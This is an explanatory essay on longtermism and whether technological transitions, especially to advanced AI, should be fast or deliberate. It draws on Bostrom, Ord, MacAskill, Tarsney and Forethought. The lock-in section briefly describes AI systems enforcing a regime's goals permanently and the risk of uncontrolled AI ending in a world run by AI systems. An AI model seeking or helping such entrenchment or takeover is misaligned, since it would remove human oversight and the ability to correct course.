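# Fast or deliberate technological transition: does the survival of a world worth living in depend on the pace?

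## What does the long-run-consequences argument say?

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that people today should care a great deal about how their actions affect the far future, meaning the centuries and millennia after everyone now living has died. Several of its defenders have considered periods of rapid technological change. According to their long-run-consequences argument, such a period might last only a few decades and still shape everything that comes after it, so the speed at which a society goes through it could matter more for its distant consequences than for its immediate ones. The argument bears on the choice between a fast transition, in which people develop and deploy a new technology as soon as they can, and a deliberate one, in which they delay the steps, put them in a chosen order, or make them conditional on evidence.

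### Technological transitions

A technological transition is a period when a new technology changes how a society lives and what it can do. Farming let people settle in one place and live off stored food. Industry replaced muscle with engines and drew workers from fields into factories. Nuclear weapons gave a few governments the means to destroy each other's cities within hours.

Most recent authors have advanced AI in mind. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares it to nuclear technology, because its harms could be global and irreversible, and to the Industrial Revolution, because it is a general-purpose technology that reorganises work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial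 Intelligence* (2019) lists other definitions with different thresholds. Allan Dafoe's requires radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, while Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues require AI that replaces humans in half or more of economically useful work.

It is not obvious that anyone could choose the pace of such a change. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, points out that general-purpose technologies have usually transformed societies very gradually and in a staggered way, because many kinds of friction slow them down. No government decided how fast farming would spread. But Garfinkel also thinks that AI which replaced human labour in most domains would probably bring unusually profound change, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can do research to produce a century's worth of technological progress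 in less than ten years. A transition that short would fall within the careers of particular politicians and company heads, some of whom might be able to speed it up or slow it down.

### The argument, step by step

1. The future may be very long and very good.
2. The people who live in it count as much as people alive now.
3. What happens during a technological transition can last.
4. The pace of a transition changes what happens in it.

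Therefore, anyone who can influence the pace of a transition should choose it mainly for its long-run effects.

The first three steps apply the general case for longtermism in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) to technological transitions. The fourth step comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse.

**The size of the future.** Premise (1) contains the word "may", and the argument handles that uncertainty with expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. They apply the same method to the human future. Suppose there is only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable, and that ten billion people live in each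 century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that outcome would contain 10<sup>17</sup> people, and a 0.1% chance of it adds 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion, to the expected number of people. That is over 10,000 times the number alive today.

This way of counting gives enormous influence to big, unlikely futures. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) illustrate this in *The case for strong longtermism* with a baseline of ten billion people per century for a million years. Being 50% confident that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, whereas being 1% confident in a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred. Their main estimate is 10<sup>24</sup> future beings, which depends on some chance of settling space or of conscious digital minds. They grant that a reader might not want the whole case to depend on such speculative scenarios,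 so they also run their calculations with 10<sup>14</sup>.

Numbers of people are only part of what "long and good" means. A more general picture comes from Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Draw a graph with time along the bottom and the value of civilisation at each moment up the side. The resulting curve is the trajectory, and the total value of the future is the area under it:

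V = v̄ × τ

Here τ is how long humanity lasts, in years, v̄ is the average value per year over that time, and v₀ is the value of a year now. The whole future is worth roughly (v̄ / v₀) × (τ / 100) times as much as the coming century. If humanity lasted a million years, and the average year were ten times as valuable as a year now, the future would be worth 10 × 10,000, or 100,000, times as much as the coming century. Either factor could be large even if the other were not.

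The height of the curve can stand for happiness minus suffering, or for something richer that includes knowledge, art or equality. But Ord has to assume that value can roughly be added up, and that each bit of it belongs to a particular time. Some moral theories don't fit these assumptions, such as the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, which can't be worked out century by century. Ord also notes that the area under the curve leaves out any parts of morality that don't concern value, such as rules that one must never break.

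**Who counts.** Premise (2) combines two separate claims. One is that the date of a benefit makes no moral difference. Greaves and colleagues defend it with a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now, where nothing else depends on the decision. It seems clear that one should save the two. Preferring the earlier rescue just because it is earlier is what economists call pure time preference.

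The other claim is that it matters whether future people get to exist at all. The torture case doesn't support this claim, because its victims exist whatever one chooses. Philosophers disagree about the claim. On an impersonal view, the good of people who may or may not come to exist also counts, so a future full of happy lives is better than an empty one. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people. Greaves and colleagues sum this up as caring "about making lives good but not about making good lives". Versions of the person-affecting view differ over which people count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the interests of existing people as his standard, and that is mainly what "person-affecting" will mean here. The calculation that gave 100 trillion people has its full force only on the impersonal view.

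Most actions leave no trace after a few centuries, but the argument includes premise (3) because some do. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with a golf ball on a windy putting green. The ball rolls to and fro on the turf, but once it drops into a hole it stays there. They call a condition that lasts in this way a persistent state, and human extinction is the clearest example.

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, which Bostrom (2003) defines in *Astronomical Waste* as an event that either wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. People can therefore survive an existential catastrophe, in a world that has lost nearly all of what it might have become. Ord suggests that a future could retain up to roughly a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had and still qualify. Lock-in is another kind of persistent state,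 in which a set of values or rulers becomes very hard to dislodge for a very long time. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who hands power to an AI system built to pursue his goals permanently.

Premise (3) requires more than an event with big effects. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives a stricter test, which requires that the later course of history depend on which way the event goes, and that the difference be about as persistent as extinction. An invention that someone else would have made twenty years later fails the first requirement.

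MacAskill and Moorhouse defend premise (4) by arguing that a technological acceleration would speed up some things and not others. They accept that if every process in history ran ten times faster, the same events would happen in the same order and only the dates would change. But people do not think, argue or learn any faster because their machines do, and many institutions keep to fixed timetables. Speeding up technology is therefore like slowing down everything that has to respond to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the past century with all its inventions, but with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

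Their worked example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. If the crisis were compressed tenfold, it would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

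This is a thought experiment backed by one participant's recollection, so it is thin evidence for how much pace matters, though it seems adequate to show that pace matters at all. One objection is that AI advisers would speed up decisions too. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers might help a good deal, but they expect human brains and institutional calendars to remain the bottleneck. They explicitly do not claim that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace.

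### What follows, and what does not

The most important word in the conclusion is "mainly". Greaves and MacAskill defend a thesis of this strength, strong longtermism, which says that in the most important decisions people face today, effects more than about a century away matter most. They accept that near-term benefits are not small, but think the best available long-term ones are many times larger. To compare them, they estimate how many lives $100 can save. Spent on malaria bednets, it saves about 0.025 lives. On their cautious figure of 10<sup>14</sup> future people, $100 saves about 0.02 lives in expectation if spent on pandemic preparedness and 0.00003 if spent on further asteroid detection, both less than bednets. Spent on AI safety, it saves 100, but they admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the estimates behind this figure. With a larger expected future population,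 all three save more lives than bednets. How far long-run effects should dominate therefore depends on how many future people one assumes, and on rough guesses about what can change the future. None of these cases concerns the pace of technological transition, so the argument needs premise (4) to connect them to it.

The conclusion is about which consideration should decide the pace, and it leaves open whether to go fast or slowly. A person who accepts all four premises might want to hurry, because each year of waiting delays the benefits and prolongs the old dangers. Another might want to wait, because a rushed transition is more likely to go badly. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, some writers hold that speeding up development is itself the best way to improve the long-term future, while others hold that where humanity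 ends up matters more than how soon it gets there. In 2003, Bostrom favoured safety over speed, at least for utilitarians who take the impersonal view.

### Three things called "slow"

People who call for a slower transition can mean quite different policies. Suppose a transition would by default begin in ten years and take twenty, finishing in year 30.

- **A later start.** The transition begins in year 15 and finishes in year 35, with every stage as long as before. Ord calls this a delay when it happens to the whole trajectory: the curve moves to the right, so that the value once due at time t − d arrives at time t.
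- **A lower speed throughout.** The transition begins in year 10 but runs at half the pace, and finishes in year 50. Ord's term is a slow-down, and it stretches the curve sideways.
- **A pause at a chosen point.** The transition begins in year 10 and runs at full speed until year 25. Everyone then stops for two years to test what they have built, and the last stage finishes in year 32.

Only a lower speed gives people more time at every stage to understand what is happening to them, the time they lack in the compressed missile crisis. A later start gives them more time beforehand. A pause adds time when someone thinks it will be most useful, which may be late in the transition. Bostrom's 2026 paper separates the time until artificial general intelligence (AI able to do roughly the full range of human mental work) becomes available from any further wait before its full deployment. For many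 of the cases he models, he recommends moving quickly through the first period and pausing briefly in the second: "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This policy is fast in development and deliberate in deployment, so it can't be classified as simply for or against speed.

Ord's shifts and stretches are also simpler than any real policy, because they move the whole of civilisation's curve at once. If a government held back one technology, medicine, weapons and political institutions would continue to develop at their own rates. Ord says that real attempts to change the pace of progress would affect some areas more than others.

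### The opposing view

The opposing view is that the present is what counts, and people often borrow Keynes's sentence "In the long run we are all dead" to express it. On this view, a society should set the pace of a transition by its effects on people over the next few years or decades, and leave people in later centuries to deal with their own problems.

Someone could believe this because they discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. They would then be denying premise (2) and would need to answer the torture case. Someone else could give all centuries equal weight and still believe it because of uncertainty about long-run effects. The pace of a transition may affect the next million years, but if nobody can tell whether going faster makes those years better or worse, those effects can't guide action. This person can accept all four premises and reject only the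 conclusion.

Or they could count only people now alive. Greaves and colleagues reply to person-affecting views in general that extinction is not the only persistent state, and that one can still try to improve the lives of whoever comes later. This reply is weaker than it first appears. As Bostrom pointed out in 2003, any action with large effects on the future also changes which people are born, so it typically makes no particular future person better off.

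## Do technological transitions fix the long-run future?

Premise (3) is that events during a technological transition can have lasting effects. A defender has to explain what would make an effect last, and why later generations wouldn't undo it.

### How an early choice can persist

Some arrangements last because each person has a reason to stick to them as long as everyone else does. Once most drivers keep left, for example, a driver who keeps right will crash, even though the choice of side hardly mattered at first. A new technology can start the same kind of process in a whole society if it leads people to accept an arrangement, since they then have less reason to dismantle it. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchical government, and this probably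 made people more accepting of hierarchy.

A choice also lasts longer when nobody remains to argue for the alternative. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill cites the crusade Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe.

Control of a decisive technology can have a similar effect without a massacre. If one country gets far enough ahead in weapons, it can stop its rivals from catching up, and its institutions then survive because they have no competition. MacAskill describes a version of this in space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely, so the initial division would largely determine who owns them for the rest of history.

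People can also entrench a choice on purpose, for instance by writing it into a constitution that is hard to amend. The founders of the United States did this with their liberal values, which have lasted for more than two centuries in modified but recognisable form.

### Why effects might wash out

Attempts at entrenchment often fail, though. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Japan made a clear decision against a technology when it almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but its government took up firearms again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

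Rulers die, their successors want different things, neighbours invade, subjects rebel, and inventions change who can defeat whom. If this continues for another million years, it is hard to see how one transition could still make a difference at the end. Philosophers call this fading of effects "washing out". An effect can also wash out because the same thing would have happened anyway, as with an invention that someone else would have made twenty years later.

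Many people who expect effects to wash out make an exception for extinction. MacAskill thinks this exception is only partial. If humans died out and most other mammals didn't, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then change who lives here more than whether anyone does. If the replacements would be about as good as humans, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears. These probabilities are guesses, but it seems right that how long an effect lasts depends on what would have happened without it.

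### What the historical evidence shows

Economists have looked for lasting effects of old technologies and institutions. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested an existing hypothesis about the plough. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so in societies that ploughed, men would have done most of the farming while women worked at home. Beliefs about a woman's proper place might then have persisted after people left farming. Alesina and colleagues found that the descendants of plough-using societies have less equal attitudes to gender today, and that fewer of the women take part in paid work, politics and business.

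Societies with unequal attitudes may have been more likely to take up the plough in the first place. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that some crops benefit much more from ploughing than others, and that climate and soil determine where those crops grow well. The differences in plough use that geography explains still predicted differences in attitudes. Alesina and colleagues also looked at children of immigrants who were all raised in the United States. Those with plough-using ancestors still held less equal beliefs, which suggests that families pass the attitudes on.

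Nathan Nunn, one of the three, had earlier used shipping records and other documents to estimate how many people slave traders took from each part of Africa. He found in 2008 that the countries that lost the most people tend to be poorer today. He and Leonard Wantchekon later found lower trust among Africans whose ethnic groups had suffered the heaviest raids.

The statistics behind such findings are in dispute. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred neighbouring districts provide fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Any two things that both increase from north to south will seem related, even if they are unconnected. Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested how much this matters by generating pairs of variables from random noise in which nearby places had similar values. Ordinary methods made the pairs look strongly related,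 and the significance levels were wrong by several orders of magnitude.

In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Kelly lists the link between the slave trade and trust among the findings in question. The plough study's comparison of immigrants' children only partly avoids the problem, because it removes differences between the countries where people live now, but their parents' countries still resemble neighbouring countries. Conley and Kelly (2024) have since proposed a new regression method for such data, so the dispute is still open.

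Even if the plough result holds up, it is weak evidence for premise (3). Alesina and colleagues' best evidence comes from societies that adopted the plough because of their soil and climate, which nobody chose. Their finding would mean that a technological transition can have effects that last many centuries, but it gives no example of a decision that could have gone differently and changed those effects.

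The early history of nuclear weapons does include such a decision. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. In 1949, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

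The Baruch Plan shows that governments can recognise the long-run stakes of a transition early and negotiate over them while the technology still has a single owner. It is much weaker evidence that a different choice would have changed the long run. The Soviet government was already working on a bomb and had little reason to trust a scheme that left the Americans armed in the meantime, so the arms race may have been coming whatever terms Baruch offered. The plan's failure also did not settle the matter permanently. From 1968, most countries signed a treaty promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, and most of them have kept to it. Eighty years is also far too short to tell a permanent effect from one that will fade in a few centuries.

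### A model of fading influence

We can't directly observe in history what lasts for a million years, but we can model how much depends on the answer. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he assumes would produce 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. For extinction risk, he counts only the benefits that arrive more than a thousand years from now.

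If the second $1 million makes the difference between survival and extinction, that difference lasts until some later event nullifies it. The event might be another catastrophe, which kills everyone after all, or the rise of a new civilisation, which would have filled the gap anyway. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant yearly rate, r. The probability that none has happened after t years is then e<sup>−rt</sup>, which works like a discount rate on the benefits. The expected value of the spending is

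EV = p × ∫ (v<sub>e</sub> + v<sub>s</sub> × n((t − t<sub>l</sub>)s)) × e<sup>−rt</sup> dt, from t = 0 to t = t<sub>f</sub>

The unit is the 10,000 healthy years that public health would provide, so the long-term option wins if EV is greater than 1. Time starts at the thousand-year mark. Tarsney's values are mostly ones that make things hard for longtermism:

- **p = 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>** is how much $1 million raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise it by one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to the task for the whole thousand years, and $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour.
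- **v<sub>e</sub> = 6 × 10<sup>5</sup>** is the value of each year of civilisation on Earth, equivalent to six billion healthy years.
- **v<sub>s</sub> = 3 × 10<sup>4</sup>** is the yearly value of each settled star, with 300 million people living around it.
- **n** is the number of stars within a given distance of Earth. Settlers set out at t<sub>l</sub> = 0 and spread at s, a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time.
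- **t<sub>f</sub> = 10<sup>14</sup>** years is when the last stars burn out.

Tarsney doesn't set a value for r, because he thinks it could plausibly be anything from nearly one in a hundred per year to practically zero. He also gives a second version in which people never leave Earth. This version omits the term for the stars and ends after 500 million years.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Average wait for one | EV if people settle the stars | EV if they stay on Earth |
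|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−2</sup> | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.012 |

If people settle the stars, reducing extinction risk beats public health as long as r is below about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. If they stay on Earth, the integral is roughly 1/r, so EV is about p × v<sub>e</sub> / r, or 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> / r. EV is then greater than 1, and reducing extinction risk still wins, only if nullifying events happen less than once in 83 million years. Tarsney calls that threshold extremely demanding, since the annual chance of another intelligent species evolving might exceed it alone. But the threshold depends heavily on his cautious value for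 p. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and Earth eventually supported a hundred times as much value as now, reducing extinction risk could still win with r as high as 0.006.

Nobody knows r, and accounting for that uncertainty strengthens the longtermist's case. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that people will settle the stars and, if they do, one chance in a thousand that r is 10<sup>−6</sup> or less. Those possibilities alone give the extinction spending an expected value of about 47. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the challenge if one maximises expected value. But he notes that this result may depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10<sup>−18</sup> or less, and he thinks it reasonable to doubt whether such tiny probabilities should decide what people do.

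Tarsney's model supports premise (3) more strongly for extinction than for anything else a transition might change. Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions or values, because later people can undo them, or achieve them later if the first attempt fails. He also sets aside efforts merely to speed up progress, since these don't put the world into a lasting state it would otherwise have missed. The pace of a transition therefore matters in his model only if it changes which lasting state the world ends up in.

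### Could future lock-in be stronger than any in the past?

Institutions and values have a high r because various forces have always disrupted them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence could remove most of these forces. They use "lock-in" to mean a sharp fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the future, after which only a much smaller range of outcomes has any serious chance. This definition is broader than the entrenchment of values or rulers, and it includes extinction.

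They argue that one cause of instability is that ideas change as people pass them on. Writing slowed this down, but nobody can ask the Bible's authors about a dilemma they never considered. A stored AI system could answer such questions, and error-correcting codes and copies in many places could preserve it almost perfectly for millions of years.

Regimes also depend on soldiers and officials, who have their own aims and sometimes stage coups. AI systems that reliably pursued the regime's goals could replace these people. If the systems' goals drifted as they learned, the regime could restart an unaltered copy of the original system and have it check the others. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

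That leaves foreign enemies and natural disasters. A regime that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies unless it encountered aliens, and it could rebuild from its copies after almost any disaster.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident in the claims about storing information and preventing disruption, but less sure that AI systems' goals could be kept stable. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years. They mostly discuss what is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

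MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that a technological transition will fix the long-run future. Rulers have always tried to stay in power, he argues, and they wouldn't need permanent control at the outset. The leaders of a world government could entrench themselves for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Even if they ran a 10% risk of losing power in every stage, however long the stage was, they would have a 12% chance of surviving twenty stages, which would last more than ten million years in total. But this depends on each period of power being used to secure one twice as long, and no regime in history has done that more than a few times in a row.

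He thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. A substantial part of the uncertainty about how well things will go could therefore be settled soon, whether or not the values that prevail are good. The figure is his judgement and isn't derived from a model.

One reason to doubt this is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues accept this but point out that if people build such systems anyway and fail to control them, the likely result is a world run by AI systems, which could be just as lasting. So this difficulty affects what might persist more than whether anything will.

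Removing a single cause of change may also do little to prevent change. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years if nobody aged. Immortal rulers would still face coups and invasions, so the case for lock-in depends on most causes of change disappearing together.

Another possibility is that societies that think carefully for long enough will arrive at the same values wherever they start. The effects of early choices would then eventually disappear. Finnveden and colleagues concede that in this case their claim would apply only to institutions that refused to pursue certain philosophical questions. They also acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its founders couldn't later change.

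Holden Karnofsky, who has argued in a series of essays that this may be the most important century, admits in *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes) that lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his case, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is far more thorough and makes a good case that premise (3) could be true of values and institutions as well as extinction, but no one has run an institution of the kind it describes for even a decade. How strongly the premise supports the argument depends on how probable such lock-in is, and the evidence on that is mostly informed guesswork.

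### Is the present unusually influential?

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit made a stronger claim than premise (3). He wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history" and that if people acted wisely in the next few centuries, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period". He hardly argued for this in print.

MacAskill's *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) identifies two views that might support Parfit's hinge claim. On the "time of perils" view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom or the settlements in space that would make it safe. On the "value lock-in" view, some people will soon be able to fix their values in place indefinitely. MacAskill takes the hinge claim to mean that the present is the most influential time ever, and he measures a time's influence by how much expected good a given amount of resources would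 do if spent directly then. He chose this definition because it bears on whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. At a 5% real return, a sum invested for 200 years grows 17,000-fold, so spending now makes sense only if current opportunities are unusually good.

MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is probably false. If there are a trillion trillion people to come, the chance that anyone picked at random is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. He doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to overcome such long odds. He also argues that people's ability to influence events has been growing. An educated European in 1600 couldn't have known how long the future might be, and held moral beliefs that now look badly wrong. If the trend continues, later generations will be more influential than ours.

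Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's odds depend on assuming that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy, which Parfit thought was in doubt. If humanity dies out soon, people alive now are a large share of everyone from now on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential, so the overall probability is at least 10% of 1/7,700, or one in 77,000. This is still low, but it is more than ten trillion times higher than MacAskill's figure, and evidence could plausibly overcome a prior that low.

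Mogensen finds it surprising that people's influence should increase over time, since earlier people shaped everything that later people know and can do. MacAskill's definition avoids this problem by excluding good done through investment, which includes recruiting more altruists. But MacAskill seems to treat changing a society's values as direct spending, and Mogensen can't find a principle that would make recruiting altruists investment but changing values direct spending.

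Mogensen's reply to the first argument seems correct, but it only answers an objection to Parfit's claim and gives no reason to believe it. Premise (3) doesn't depend on that claim, because a transition could have permanent effects even if some later century will matter more. MacAskill also grants that there are strong arguments for thinking this century unusually influential. His case for waiting doesn't apply well to the pace of a transition. Money invested for 200 years may do a great deal of good when it is finally spent, but it can't change the speed of a transition that finished 180 years earlier.

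## How does the cost of delay compare with the cost of catastrophe?

A slower transition delays any benefits of the new technology, but a catastrophe during the transition could destroy them altogether. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom compares these losses for a utilitarian who takes the impersonal view. He estimates that the loss from delay is enormous, but still concludes that safety should come before speed.

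### What a century of delay costs

Stars are already burning, and nobody is using most of their energy. A civilisation with sufficiently advanced technology could settle other star systems and use that energy to support people. Until it does, those people don't get to live. To estimate how many lives are at stake, Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and supposes that its inhabitants would be digital minds:

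- The supercluster contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.
- Computers powered by one star could perform about 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, on one estimate of what advanced nanotechnology would allow.
- A human brain performs roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second or fewer.

The number of minds that could run at once is therefore 10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup>, or 10<sup>38</sup>. If each lives for a century, a century of delay loses 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> per second.

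This figure assumes that a computer simulating a brain would have experiences like a person's. Bostrom also gives a lower estimate that doesn't need this assumption. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> of them. Each second of delay would then lose the potential for more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

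Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. He assumes that the lives would be worth living, that a person's welfare counts just as much when many others are happy, and that a benefit is worth the same whenever it occurs. The last two assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. If a future's value depended partly on diversity, each extra person might add a little less than the one before, but the total loss could still be enormous.

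These estimates seem to make an overwhelming case for speed. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would make at least ten trillion more lives possible, and few other actions could do as much good.

### Why Bostrom chooses safety

That reasoning leaves out how small the loss from delay is as a share of everything that could be lost. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. A decade is a hundred-millionth of a billion years. An existential catastrophe would lose all or nearly all of the future, so even a small change in its probability matters more than a delay of that length. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

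A simple formula shows where a figure like this comes from. Suppose humanity has probability p of surviving the transition, and survival leads to a good future lasting T years. Delaying the transition by d years shortens that future to T − d, but raises the probability of survival by D. The delay is worthwhile if

(p + D)(T − d) > pT

or, rearranged, if

d < T × D / (p + D)

Suppose p is 99% and the delay would raise it to 100%. The right-hand side is then one hundredth of T:

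| Length of the future (T) | Longest worthwhile delay for a one-point gain |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |

The 10<sup>38</sup> lives don't appear in this formula. If every year of the future contained a trillion times as many people, both sides of the inequality would be a trillion times larger and the answer would be the same. The comparison between speed and safety therefore depends on how long the future lasts. Someone who expects it to last a billion years should accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety, but someone who expects only a century should refuse to wait even two years for a one-percentage-point gain.

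Discounting has much the same effect as a shorter future. At a constant rate of 1% a year, the whole future counts for about as much as 100 undiscounted years, so the longest worthwhile delay is again about one year. Beard and Kaczmarek defend a form of discounting in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, arguing that moral concern for future wellbeing should decline over time. Whether such a view would overturn Bostrom's conclusion depends on how fast the concern declines. A rate of one in a million per year would still allow a delay of 10,000 years.

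The formula overstates the cost of delay by giving no value to the lives people lead while they wait. It also assumes that the future ends on a fixed date, so a later start shortens it, and that waiting makes survival more likely. Bostrom advises maximising the probability that people eventually settle space, which does not always mean going slowly. If a pause made a nuclear war more likely, D would be negative, and his advice would be to hurry. He gives different advice to utilitarians who count only people now alive, since those people may die of old age before the technology arrives.

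### The physical cost of waiting

The formula measures delay in lost years, but waiting also reduces how much of the universe people could ever reach. Ord (2021) calculates this loss in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

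This region has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year per year. Its volume depends on the cube of the radius, so each year it loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume. That is roughly one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies.

| Delay | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
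| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |

After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be within reach. Slower spacecraft can reach fewer galaxies in total, but the percentage lost by waiting is almost the same at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worth it if it improved either the chance of survival or what people did in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. On this measure, a one-percentage-point gain in survival would justify a delay of about 50 million years. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) had already rejected "a grand strategy of haste" for the same reason.

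Stars also burn fuel while people wait. But Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Nobody knows whether a civilisation could harness that process, but if it could, the starlight it had missed would be tiny compared with its energy supply.

All of this assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies people could reach, and so less reason to hurry. In a rival model, the expansion speeds up even more and would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which would give people much more reason to hurry. Ord says that observations don't yet exclude either possibility.

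A rougher argument, from an entry on the EA Forum, leads to a similar answer. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if its usable resources were declining by much more than one part in 10 billion per year. A decade of delay would then lose about a billionth of everything attainable. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe during the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times more.

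### If every century is as dangerous as this one

Physics allows a very long future, but people could still destroy themselves early in it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people who think existential risk is high have less reason than they suppose to think that reducing it is astronomically important. He accepts expected-value reasoning and doesn't rely on discounting, so sharing Bostrom's ethics isn't enough reason to dismiss his objection.

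Thorstad begins with a model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity reaches the end of this century with probability 1 − r, the end of the next with probability (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. If only completed centuries count, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

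With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks unchanged, the expected value of the future rises by only fv. Reducing the risk from 20% to 19% cuts it by one twentieth, which gains 5% of a century's value, or 0.05v. Multiplying the extra chance of survival by the value of survival gives the same answer. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for that century and can expect 4v from later ones, for a total of 5v. An extra 1% chance of 5v is worth 0.05v.

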